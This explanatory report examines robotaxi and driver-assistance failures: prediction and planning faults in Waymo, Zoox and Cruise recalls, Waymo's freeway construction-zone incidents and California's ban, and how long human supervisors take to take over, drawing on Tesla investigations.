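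Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, as the second collision shows. Several human drivers might each have judged the pickup differently. Waymo updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January and filed the recall in February. NHTSA (2024) counted 444 affected systems.

### Too sure that a car would pull out

An unoccupied Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas on 8 April 2025, causing no injuries. The car had edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes an "inaccurately confident prediction" that such a car would continue into the lane. A robotaxi that planned its path around this prediction could be unable to respond in time when the car stopped.

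A planner can respond to such a forecast by steering instead of braking. If it expects the other car to keep moving, it may steer toward the space that car would leave behind it, which stays blocked if the car stops. Zoox has not described the planned path, so this is only one possible explanation.

Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. A vehicle braking at 6 m/s² needs about 27 metres to stop from 40 mph, compared with 10 metres from 25 mph, so a faster vehicle has less opportunity to correct its plan after the forecast changes. Zoox paused all driverless driving after the crash. Two days later it resumed service in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph, and by 17 April it had updated every vehicle on public roads. The recall covered 270 vehicles.

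This is the clearest admission of overconfidence in these filings. If the predictor had still given a substantial probability to the car stopping, the planner could have chosen a slower, more cautious plan. Zoox doesn't report the probability its software assigned, or whether forecasts with the same stated confidence were usually right.

### When pulling over was the harmful choice

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi steered slightly to the right and braked hard but still hit her, at 18.6 mph according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then set off again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

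The software was carrying out a fallback that Cruise had designed for use after a collision. The vehicle would either stay still or leave the traffic lane, depending on what it had hit, which part of it took the impact and how severe the collision seemed. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) states that the software mistook this for a side collision, so it tried to leave the lane when it should have stayed still.

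Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent identified three errors that led the taxi to move on. The software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and misjudged the car's position. These were mostly errors of perception rather than motion prediction, and they caused a manoeuvre meant to reduce risk to do further harm.

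Prediction may also have failed before the taxi hit her. The software had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. But *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that the taxi's programming prevented it from recognising that a pedestrian in the adjacent lane was about to be hit. Forecasting each road user separately would not have been enough, because the danger to the taxi came from a collision between two others. The same paper argues that the taxi could have avoided its initial impact with the woman in several ways.

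Once the taxi had stopped, it could have protected the pedestrian without a correct forecast by staying still until a person had checked the scene. The software had lost track of her, although one of its cameras could partly see her legs. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* recommends waiting for such remote confirmation. Waiting would block a lane for some minutes, which is a minor inconvenience after a collision that may have involved a pedestrian.

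Cruise recalled 950 systems and developed an update that it said would have kept the taxi stationary. The faulty collision software had been in use since October 2021. The defect could therefore have been present for almost two years without causing a known crash of this kind, because it appeared only when a person was lying low in front of the vehicle.

A related weakness appeared in Zoox's software a month after the company's Las Vegas crash. On 8 May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi started to move but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explains that the software could, at less than 0.5 m/s, stop detecting a person lying in certain places right next to the vehicle, which meant it could not forecast that person's movement either. Zoox again recalled 270 vehicles.

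### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. According to preliminary NTSB findings reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the girl got out of the last of five vehicles queued at a junction and quickly crossed the road between it and the fourth. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

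Waymo says its car had slowed to 6 mph by the time it hit the child. It also says that, according to a peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Thubron, *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*). The energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so it would have been more than five times as high at 14 mph.

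The comparison favours the software's reactions, but it doesn't show whether the car was driving carefully enough beforehand. The modelled driver in "the same situation" presumably starts at the same 17 mph. A careful driver might already have been going slower near a school at drop-off time, with a queue of cars hiding the kerb.

If the child had appeared at the same distance and the car had braked just as hard, a slightly lower approach speed would have prevented the collision. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so the distance in which the car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph would have been enough to stop it completely from √(17² − 6²), or 15.9 mph. At 15 mph, it would have stopped before reaching her. The calculation relies on Waymo's figure for the impact speed and is sensitive to the exact timing, but it shows how much can depend on the speed chosen before anyone is visible.

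This is a planning question even if the software made no prediction error. A planner can't forecast the path of a child it hasn't detected, but it can allow for someone stepping out from between stopped cars. NHTSA opened an investigation within days, and Thubron expected it to examine whether the car had behaved normally for a school zone. On 10 March 2026, Land Line reported that a separate NTSB investigation was still under way, and the agency had published only preliminary findings. In those findings, the NTSB doesn't identify a cause or endorse Waymo's comparison with a human driver.

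### What the companies' accounts leave out

In their recall filings for the four wrong-forecast cases, the companies did not say whether missing or unrepresentative training data caused the error. The standard form has a field for the cause of the defect. Cruise entered "NR", for "not reported", on its forms for the bus (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029*, 2023), the left turn and the dragging. Zoox filled in the field for its Las Vegas crash, but only repeated that the prediction was wrongly confident. Waymo identified the pickup's orientation as the trigger, but did not explain why its software handled that orientation badly.

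Several causes would fit the same description. The predictor may have been trained on too few similar examples, a hand-written assumption may have been wrong, or an update may have introduced a programming error. The bus crash looks more like one of the last two, because the fault appeared with a particular release, but a retrained model could also have introduced it. To tell these causes apart, an investigator would need the software's candidate paths and their probabilities, and a count of similar scenes in the training data. The companies have published neither for these crashes.

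Prediction and planning errors can also be hard to separate. In the left-turn crash, a better forecast might have prevented the collision, but so might a plan that allowed for a worse outcome than the one forecast. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a clearer planning failure, in which cars could start moving and pass a stopped school bus because the software judged that they were blocking the bus.

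The filings also reflect how each company wants the public to see the event. Cruise called its left-turn crash "singular" and "exceptional" and described its filing as voluntary, though its *Equipment Recall Report* (2022) states that NHTSA had suggested filing it. In the dragging case, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits partly because it believed Cruise had failed to disclose at a meeting that the taxi had moved forward and dragged the woman. Cruise itself reported the department's reason when it released the reviews it had commissioned. Outside researchers depend on the same material. Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, based his analysis of the crash on those reviews (Koopman, 2024).

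These cases don't measure how often wrong forecasts happen, because a wrong forecast that ends in a sudden stop or a near miss will usually produce no recall. They also don't measure how often a company's fix worked, since the evidence that a crash "would not recur" comes mostly from the company's own simulations and tests.

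## What happens when driverless fleets meet situations they handle badly?

When driverless cars keep making the same mistake, the company that runs them can change the software or keep the cars away from the conditions that cause it. Waymo has used both approaches since late 2025, after its taxis entered closed freeway lanes, drove into flood water and passed stopped school buses. After the first remedies, its taxis had more incidents on freeways and around school buses, and apparently on flooded roads too.

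### Thirteen entries on three days

Waymo opened its freeway service to the public in November 2025 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Miami followed in May 2026 and Austin in September, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Freeways leave less room for error than city streets. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 6 m/s², a car needs about 97 metres to stop from 70 mph and 22 metres from 30 mph. Roadworks can also make the car's map wrong. In KJZZ's *Waymo pulled its driverless cars from all U.S. freeways. Here's why* (2026), Andrew Hawkins, transportation editor of The Verge, says the cars struggle where a human driver would not partly because they rely on detailed maps.

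Press accounts give different totals for the incidents that followed. Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), lists 13 cases in April and May in which a vehicle entered a freeway construction zone. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) takes its autumn figures from a later filing.

| Date in 2026 | Entries | What the cars did |
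|---|---|---|
| 11 April | 1 | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix |
| 19 April | 5 | The same |
| 18 May | 7 | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 1 October to 6 November | 8 | Entered closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | 3 | Entered closed freeway lanes |

After the Phoenix entries, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced measures to make the fleet more aware of closures. Less than a month later came the seven entries in the Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its Safety Board decided on a recall. It covered 3,871 vehicles, all those with the fifth-generation system that could use freeways without a driver. Waymo began installing new software on 16 June, started returning to the freeways on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June. (Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all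 freeway rides* dates the return to July.)

The spring entries fell on only three days. Cars with the same software can all misread the same closure, just as the two Waymos in Phoenix both misjudged the same towed pickup. If the five cars on 19 April all met the same closed ramp, they repeated one failure five times, but the filing doesn't show whether they did. Counting closures instead of cars therefore gives a better estimate of how many kinds of closure the software mishandles, although each car is a separate danger to the people working on the road.

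### Missing a closure and misjudging it

Waymo left the form's cause field blank, but wrote in the defect description that the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. Fixing one of these errors can leave the other in place.

Suppose a car can change lanes to avoid a lorry drifting towards it. The software estimates the probability p that the neighbouring lane is closed. The planner assigns a penalty of C to entering a closed lane and 3 to staying beside the lorry, and it changes lanes if p × C is less than 3.

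- With p = 0.2 and C = 10, the expected cost of moving is 2, so the car enters the closed lane. The planner weighed the danger sensibly, but the software had barely recognised the closure.
- With p = 0.9 and C = 2, the expected cost is 1.8, so the car also enters. This time the software was almost sure that the lane was closed, and the planner treated that as a minor matter.

Raising C to 10 in the second case brings the expected penalty to 9 and keeps the car out of the closed lane. C was already 10 in the first case, so fixing that error takes better recognition, which would not fix the second case on its own. These numbers are invented, and Waymo hasn't published how its planner weighs hazards. An engineer with the recordings could still tell the two errors apart by checking whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car crossed the line of cones.

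The Phoenix entries look like recognition errors, since the cars "did not recognize" the ramp closure signs. The roadworks had been planned, so an up-to-date list of closures could also have kept the cars away. Waymo gives both explanations for the Bay Area entries but doesn't say how many of the seven cars each applies to.

The cars also failed to slow down after entering closed construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, told CBS News that his taxi sped up despite construction signs, lights and police in the distance. Police chased the car before it left the freeway. A car that has missed the cones can still detect the workers and machinery beyond them, and slowing down would make a collision less likely and less severe.

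The June software was meant to deal with all of this. Waymo told NHTSA in an amended filing on 2 July that the software improved recognition of construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and lowered the car's speed when it detected that it might be inside one. The company had also changed its operations to keep cars out of planned roadworks and to allow more remote assistance if one got in. A car still slows down only if it recognizes a possible construction zone, so one that mistakes a closed lane for an open one gets no benefit from that change.

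Planning errors alone can cause this kind of failure, as they did for purely learned planners in Ghosh and colleagues' simulated work zones. Those tests don't show whether Waymo's planner has the same weakness.

### The police traffic break

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. These were presumably among the eight such entries that Waymo counted up to 6 November. That day, Waymo narrowed the conditions in which its cars could use freeways, to reduce their exposure to closed lanes. On 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed for roadworks, according to a Reuters story that Boursorama published in French as *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*.

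The more widely seen incident took place on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. California Highway Patrol cars were holding back all the traffic behind them, a maneuver called a traffic break, when a Waymo tried to get past. Rivers reports that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes a video in which an officer swerved in front of the car to make it slow down.

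Waymo has not published a cause for this incident. A wrong forecast may have contributed, but the car could have overtaken even with a correct one. If the predictor correctly forecast the patrol car's path as that of a slow vehicle with free space beside it, a planner that treated it like any other slow vehicle would still overtake. The software needed to recognise that the manoeuvre means nobody may pass. Hawkins told KJZZ that the car failed to detect some of the officer's hand signals, which would make recognition at least part of the problem.

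The June repair may not have applied here. According to Waymo's filing, the new software responded better to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. None of the accounts of the traffic break mentions roadworks.

Waymo had another problem with police instructions on 8 May of the same year. A Waymo followed an officer's directions at a junction, something then blocked its view of the officer, and it had a collision, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, which retells the recall filing, adds that the officer had signalled the car to stop, and that it moved off once crossing traffic hid him and the junction looked clear. If that is right, the software dropped an order that it should have obeyed until someone cancelled it.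 The Cruise taxi that ran into a bus had the opposite fault, because its software kept relying on an outdated assumption.

### California's ban and its new powers

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. The order covers Waymo's permits for deployment and for driverless testing, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. CBS News reports that the department also said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action over incidents in May.

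Waymo suspended commercial freeway rides in all its markets on the same day, but the public did not learn of either decision until 17 November. It kept testing on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). It also continued its service on ordinary streets, where it says it provides more than half a million trips a week.

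In its public reply, Waymo said that the encounters on US 101 had caused no injuries or collisions and that it was working with the state to resume freeway driving. It did not mention the traffic break, which happened on a different freeway. Potter reports that the company also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They may well be rare per trip, but "isolated" is hard to defend because Waymo's own recall filing, made public a week later, lists 11 entries in 40 days.

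That filing was one of two recalls that Waymo submitted on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for the collision after the officer's signal. Each covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. Waymo described them to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* as "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach". The company had finished the update for officers' signals on 6 November. For closed lanes it had no repair at the end of the month, and the remedy was to stay off the freeways. (On 23 November, Hawkins had told KJZZ that the fleet already had an update for the freeway problems. The filings don't support that.)

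The DMV had adopted new rules on 28 April. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (California DMV, 2026) says they allow the agency to limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions when public safety requires it. The freeway ban is such a limit, although the DMV hasn't said in its published statements whether it relied on the new rules or on older ones. In 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits altogether. A narrower order lets the state act on one weakness while the rest of the service continues, but it works only if the weakness is confined to places or conditions that someone can define in advance.

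Under the same rules, police can send the company a notice when one of its cars commits a moving violation. Local emergency officials can electronically declare an area off limits, and the company must direct its cars to leave within two minutes. Some provisions took effect immediately and others are being phased in. An electronic boundary protects a fire scene even from cars that can't recognise one, but it would do little to stop a car from trying to pass a moving traffic break.

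Companies must also complete 50,000 miles of testing at each stage before they deploy cars of this size, and prepare a structured argument that the vehicle and its operation are safe. That distance is too short to reveal rare failures reliably. If a car wrongly entered a closed lane once every 100,000 miles on average, there would be about a 61% chance (e^−0.5) of seeing no such error in 50,000 miles of testing.

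### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a defect in which the car may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The recall covered 3,791 vehicles.

Recognition largely worked in this case, so the fault lies mostly in planning. The filing doesn't include the reason the car kept going. Stopping in a lane on a fast road is dangerous, so a planner that weighs that risk against the risk of entering the water could make the car creep forward. Or the software may have detected the water but not its depth. In that case slowing down is a reasonable first response, but the plan also has to include a point where the car stops unless there is evidence that the road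 is passable.

As a first remedy, Waymo used weather controls and map changes from 20 April to keep cars away from fast roads when flooding was likely. It did not change the driving software. In its reply of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), the regulator NHTSA noted that a final remedy was still missing and asked for an amended report.

That May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News. The company had applied the April limits to every affected car, so the limits were evidently not enough. They relied on forecasts of where water would collect and covered only faster streets. The forecasts may have been wrong, or the cars may have entered slower streets that the limits didn't cover, but the public record doesn't show which happened.

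### School buses

US law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. Waymo's cars stopped or slowed, but some then set off again too early because they were programmed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's December 2025 recall filing, this older instruction caused trouble only after a software release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.

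This is the best documented case in Waymo's filings of a change to a predictor causing a planning fault. The rule had presumably been harmless because the old predictor seldom predicted that a waiting bus would try to get past. The new one did so more often, and the planner acted on those predictions. A developer who compared the two predictors only by their forecast errors might have judged the new one better.

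The first known case came on 22 September 2025, about a week after the release had reached most of the fleet. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and announced the recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. It linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and reported no collisions.

By 1 December, the Austin school district had counted 20 citations since the start of the school year, the latest of them after the repair, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving there while children were getting on and off buses, and said that the company refused. Waymo tied only 12 citations in all its cities to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's were outside its count. Some of those probably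 had other causes, which fixing this fault would not have addressed.

On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal inquiry into whether the repair had been adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it was reviewing had happened after the repair, as Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports. That sounds damning, but the period after the repair was also much longer. About nine weeks passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update, and another 51 weeks before the inquiry opened. If the repair had done nothing and incidents had continued at a constant weekly rate, 85% of them would have come afterwards. If it had cut the rate by 80%, the share would still be 53%. (Both figures ignore school holidays and the growth of the fleet.)

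The regulator's finding shows that the repair did not end the problem, though it may still have helped. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is better evidence than a promise, but a car is cited only if somebody records and reports it. At least one later incident started outside the driving software, when a remote assistant in Austin gave a car the wrong answer on 12 January 2026.

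### Why a repair may not last

A repair can be too narrow, covering the reported cases but not others that need the same skill. This explanation fits the freeway record well up to June. The measures taken after the Phoenix entries dealt with the kind of closure announced by signs on a ramp, and the next cars entered between cones. The explanation fits the autumn entries less well, because the June software was supposed to recognise construction zones in general and the cars still entered them. Either the software had learned too few kinds of closure, or it recognised some of the new ones but gave them too little weight. Waymo has not said which, telling Reuters only that the entries happened in unusual circumstances.

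Engineers try to catch such problems with regression testing, running each new release through a fixed set of scenarios that someone has already thought of or recorded to check that nothing has become worse. If a release passes 300 scenarios without a failure, the engineers can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than about 1% of situations drawn in the same way. The result is almost no evidence of how the release will handle kinds of situations missing from the set. Even a 1% failure rate may be too high, because a fleet that encountered 1,000 stopped school buses a week could mishandle as many as ten of them.

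Gaps of this kind may explain Waymo's repeated incidents, but that is an inference. The company says it installed the school-bus correction "following successful validation", but it doesn't describe the tests. The filing shows that Waymo sent the August release to its fleet with a fault that earlier releases did not have, so any tests it ran beforehand either missed the fault or did not stop the release.

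Fixing one fault can also create another. The planner gave too much weight to keeping out of a bus's way in the school-bus fault, and to avoiding other hazards in the freeway fault. The June software gave construction zones more weight, which should keep cars out of closed lanes but could also make them slower to swerve into one when that is the only way to avoid a crash. No public document reports such a case.

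Waymo's growth makes it hard to judge how well the repairs worked. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 13 times in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 times in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Between those periods, Waymo added freeways in Austin and, as Engadget notes, expanded its California service area in August, so the June software may have reduced the number of entries per mile even though the totals are similar. Waymo hasn't published how many freeway miles its cars drove in each period, or how many closures they met and handled correctly. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether the repairs failed or helped too little.

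## Can the person in the driving seat take over in time?

A person in the driving seat usually needs two or three seconds to take over after a clear warning, which is often quick enough. But when the software makes a wrong prediction with high confidence, it gives no warning, so the person has to notice the error without help. People are bad at watching for rare faults. In many of the Tesla crashes that US investigators examined, the driver reacted late or not at all, although the danger had been visible for several seconds.

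### Supervising and standing by

Level 3 automation relies on a takeover request, but the car won't issue one for a wrong forecast that its runtime monitor misses. The car then has no human safeguard, because its user may be reading. The driver of a level 2 car is supposed to be watching the road, but is a safeguard only if they notice the software's mistake.

Even an attentive supervisor has little time, partly because they first have to work out whether the software is going to act. If a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary lorry, the software has to start braking 150 metres away to stop comfortably, at 3 m/s². A driver who brakes hard, at 6 m/s², needs 75 metres. The car covers the 75 metres in between in 2.5 seconds, during which the driver has to notice that it isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and reach the brake. Drivers could avoid the problem by braking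 early at every queue, but then they would get little use from the system.

In town, a supervisor may have no time to take over. The car that turned 25 metres ahead, for example, left about 0.4 seconds to start braking. A supervisor can prevent that crash only by slowing down before the software makes a visible mistake.

### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the interval between a takeover request, or a critical event on the road, and the driver's first response. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. These produced 520 average takeover times, one for each test condition, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. At 30 m/s a car covers 82 metres in that time. The averages ranged from 0.69 seconds (21 metres) to 19.79 seconds (594 metres). The longest came from an experiment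 that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

Drivers take longer to take over when they have more time available. An earlier review of 25 experiments, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had 3 seconds available and 3.04 seconds when they had 7. Drivers use some of the extra time for useful things like checking the mirrors and sitting up properly, so a slow takeover isn't necessarily a bad one.

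In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers, such as a planned motorway exit. Twenty-six drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to resume control. According to Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*, they drove in a simulator at 70 mph and took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. At 30 m/s, a car travels 57 to 771 metres in that time. Drivers took longer when reading, and their times varied more.

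In experiments, drivers took an average of 1.33 seconds longer to take over with a phone or other handheld device than without one. A car moving at 30 m/s travels 40 metres in that time. Looking at a fixed screen added only 0.29 seconds. Moving the hands back to the controls can take longer than seeing and understanding the warning, which may explain much of the difference.

Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that estimates takeover time for different combinations of conditions. The table applies the model to the stationary lorry, assuming that the driver first responds when the lorry is 150 metres away or closer, and brakes at 6 m/s². All four drivers in the table are using a level 3 system in an urgent situation and looking at something other than the road.

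| Driver's task | Audible takeover request? | Average takeover time | Distance before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands free | Yes | 2.15 s | 65 m | Stops 10 m short |
| Hands free | No | 2.66 s | 80 m | Hits the lorry at 27 km/h |
| Handheld device | Yes | 2.71 s | 81 m | Hits the lorry at 31 km/h |
| Handheld device | No | 3.35 s | 101 m | Hits the lorry at 63 km/h |

Fatigue is harder to assess. Drivers with their eyes closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers without a task, but this comparison rests on at most five experiments, and many others did not record how drowsy their participants were. A driver who is fully asleep could take far longer than any of these averages.

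Most of the experiments probably underestimate takeover times. Participants were about a second faster the second time they met a takeover situation, and most experiments tested the same people under several conditions. The averages also leave out people who never responded. Only five experiments used a real car. Drivers in a simulator may feel less urgency and respond more slowly, which could instead lead to overestimates.

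The most serious gap in this evidence is on silent failures, in which the car doesn't ask the driver to take over. Only 34 of the 520 average takeover times came from conditions without a takeover request. In experiments that tested both conditions, leaving out the request added 0.58 seconds. Even without a request, the experiments timed drivers from a definite event, such as an obstacle appearing. A supervisor watching a car that has misjudged a merging driver may get no such cue.

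### The slowest drivers and the quality of the response

Average takeover times also hide the slowest drivers, who are most likely to crash. University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which reports on Eriksson and Stanton's work, urges designers to allow for the whole range of times. If takeover times averaged 2.7 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, one driver in 100 would need more than 6.6 seconds, or 199 metres at 30 m/s. One in 1,000 would need more than 9.2 seconds. The spread is invented for this example, and Zhang and colleagues warn that their averages can't be used to set a safe amount of warning time.

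A quick response may also be the wrong one. Many experiments stop timing when the driver turns the wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal 10% of the way. A startled driver can do either without knowing what is in the next lane. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers with little time or a heavy mental workload responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. One earlier review concluded that a fully distracted driver needs at least 7 seconds to take over successfully, and another suggested that 10 seconds is enough. Both figures are well above the average time drivers take to touch the controls.

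### Why people stop watching

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, pointed out that engineers automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it, then ask a person to make sure the automation works. She noted that even motivated people struggle to keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Operators also lose skills they don't use, yet they have to handle the unusual situations that demand the most skill.

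This decline in vigilance can affect someone who is trying hard to pay attention, whereas a complacent person has come to trust the system and attends to something else. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it. This suggests that telling drivers to supervise will not be enough if the car drives well and there is a phone within reach.

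Better software can make supervision worse. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 kilometres and its driver misses 1% of them, one mistake goes uncorrected every 10,000 kilometres. If an update makes such mistakes ten times rarer but the driver now misses 10%, the result is the same. These figures are illustrative, and drivers' attention may decline more slowly than the software improves. But the car's error rate alone is not enough to judge how safe the car and driver are together.

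Drivers' behaviour on public roads fits this account. The operator in Uber's fatal Tempe crash had worked alone on a route that the company's cars had driven thousands of times. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research group, reported on 14 people who used a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. They quickly learned to silence attention reminders, usually by nudging the wheel, before the warnings became more insistent. The sample was small, but it shows that people can learn to meet a monitoring system's requirements without supervising the car.

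More recent evidence is less systematic. In 2026 the US congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the transport secretary about 43 videos, collected by NBC News, that appear to show people asleep in the driving seats of moving Teslas. Seventeen dated from that year, according to *ABD'li vekilden Tesla'nın Autopilot ve FSD sistemlerine ilişkin NHTSA'ya harekete geçme çağrısı*, a Turkish news report. The videos can't show how common this is, and some may be staged, but they are some evidence that the problem did not end with the early systems.

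### Autopilot and the 2023 recall

Tesla's Autopilot keeps the car in its lane and controls its speed. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021 after 11 crashes at scenes where emergency vehicles had stopped. Most of the scenes were marked by warning lights, flares or cones. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that the investigation covered about 765,000 vehicles.

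NHTSA closed this investigation in April 2024, having found 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle in its path. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. A car at 30 m/s travels 150 metres in five seconds, the same distance as in the lorry example, so an attentive driver at that speed would have had about 2.5 seconds to respond before hard braking became necessary. Most of the drivers whose actions NHTSA could reconstruct braked or steered too late, or not at all.

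Because these cases are all crashes, they exclude drivers who intervened successfully and can't show how often supervision fails. They do show that many drivers had time to act but didn't use it. Either better forecasts or drivers who were watching the road might have prevented some of these collisions.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles because Autopilot's controls did not do enough to prevent misuse. Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but carried out the recall. Its software update made visual alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switch on automatic steering, and let the car suspend the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

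NHTSA opened a new inquiry into this remedy four months later, citing crashes in updated cars and its own tests. Digital Trends' list of regulatory events up to October 2026 includes no outcome for the inquiry. A software update can reach almost every car without changing what drivers do, so the number of cars updated is weak evidence that the remedy worked.

### The investigations of Full Self-Driving

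Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also responds to traffic lights and chooses lanes, but it is a level 2 system. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into 2,882,566 vehicles that could use it. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reported incidents, with 14 crashes, 23 injuries and no deaths.

Most reports describe cars that ran red lights or moved into lanes for oncoming traffic. In six crashes, a Tesla entered a junction against a red light and hit other vehicles. Some of the cars in the red-light reports had first stopped completely. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggests a repeatable fault, and Tesla has since acted on the problem there.

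NHTSA's main question is whether these unexpected manoeuvres "forestall the driver's supervision". A driver waiting at a red light in a car that has stopped correctly has little reason to keep a foot over the brake. If the car then accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² after one second, the car travels 1.3 metres before stopping. If the driver brakes after two seconds, it travels 5.3 metres, which could put its front in the path of crossing traffic. Some complainants said that the car gave no indication of what it was about to do.

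On 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for more data, including on how well the system recognises signals, signs and lane markings (*Information Request ID PE25012-01*, 2025). Digital Trends lists no further step in the investigation up to October 2026. The investigation appears to still be a preliminary evaluation, the stage at which NHTSA assesses whether there may be a defect.

A separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility has gone further. NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2024 after four crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering 3,203,754 vehicles. The upgrade doesn't establish a defect, but Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains that such a step means the agency has found signs of a real and significant problem.

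By then NHTSA was examining nine crashes involving Tesla's FSD. NHTSA (2026) says it will assess whether FSD can detect that its view has deteriorated and "alert the driver with sufficient time to respond". In the crashes it had reviewed, the system gave no alert or gave one only immediately before impact. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes the agency's finding that, in each of a further group of crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

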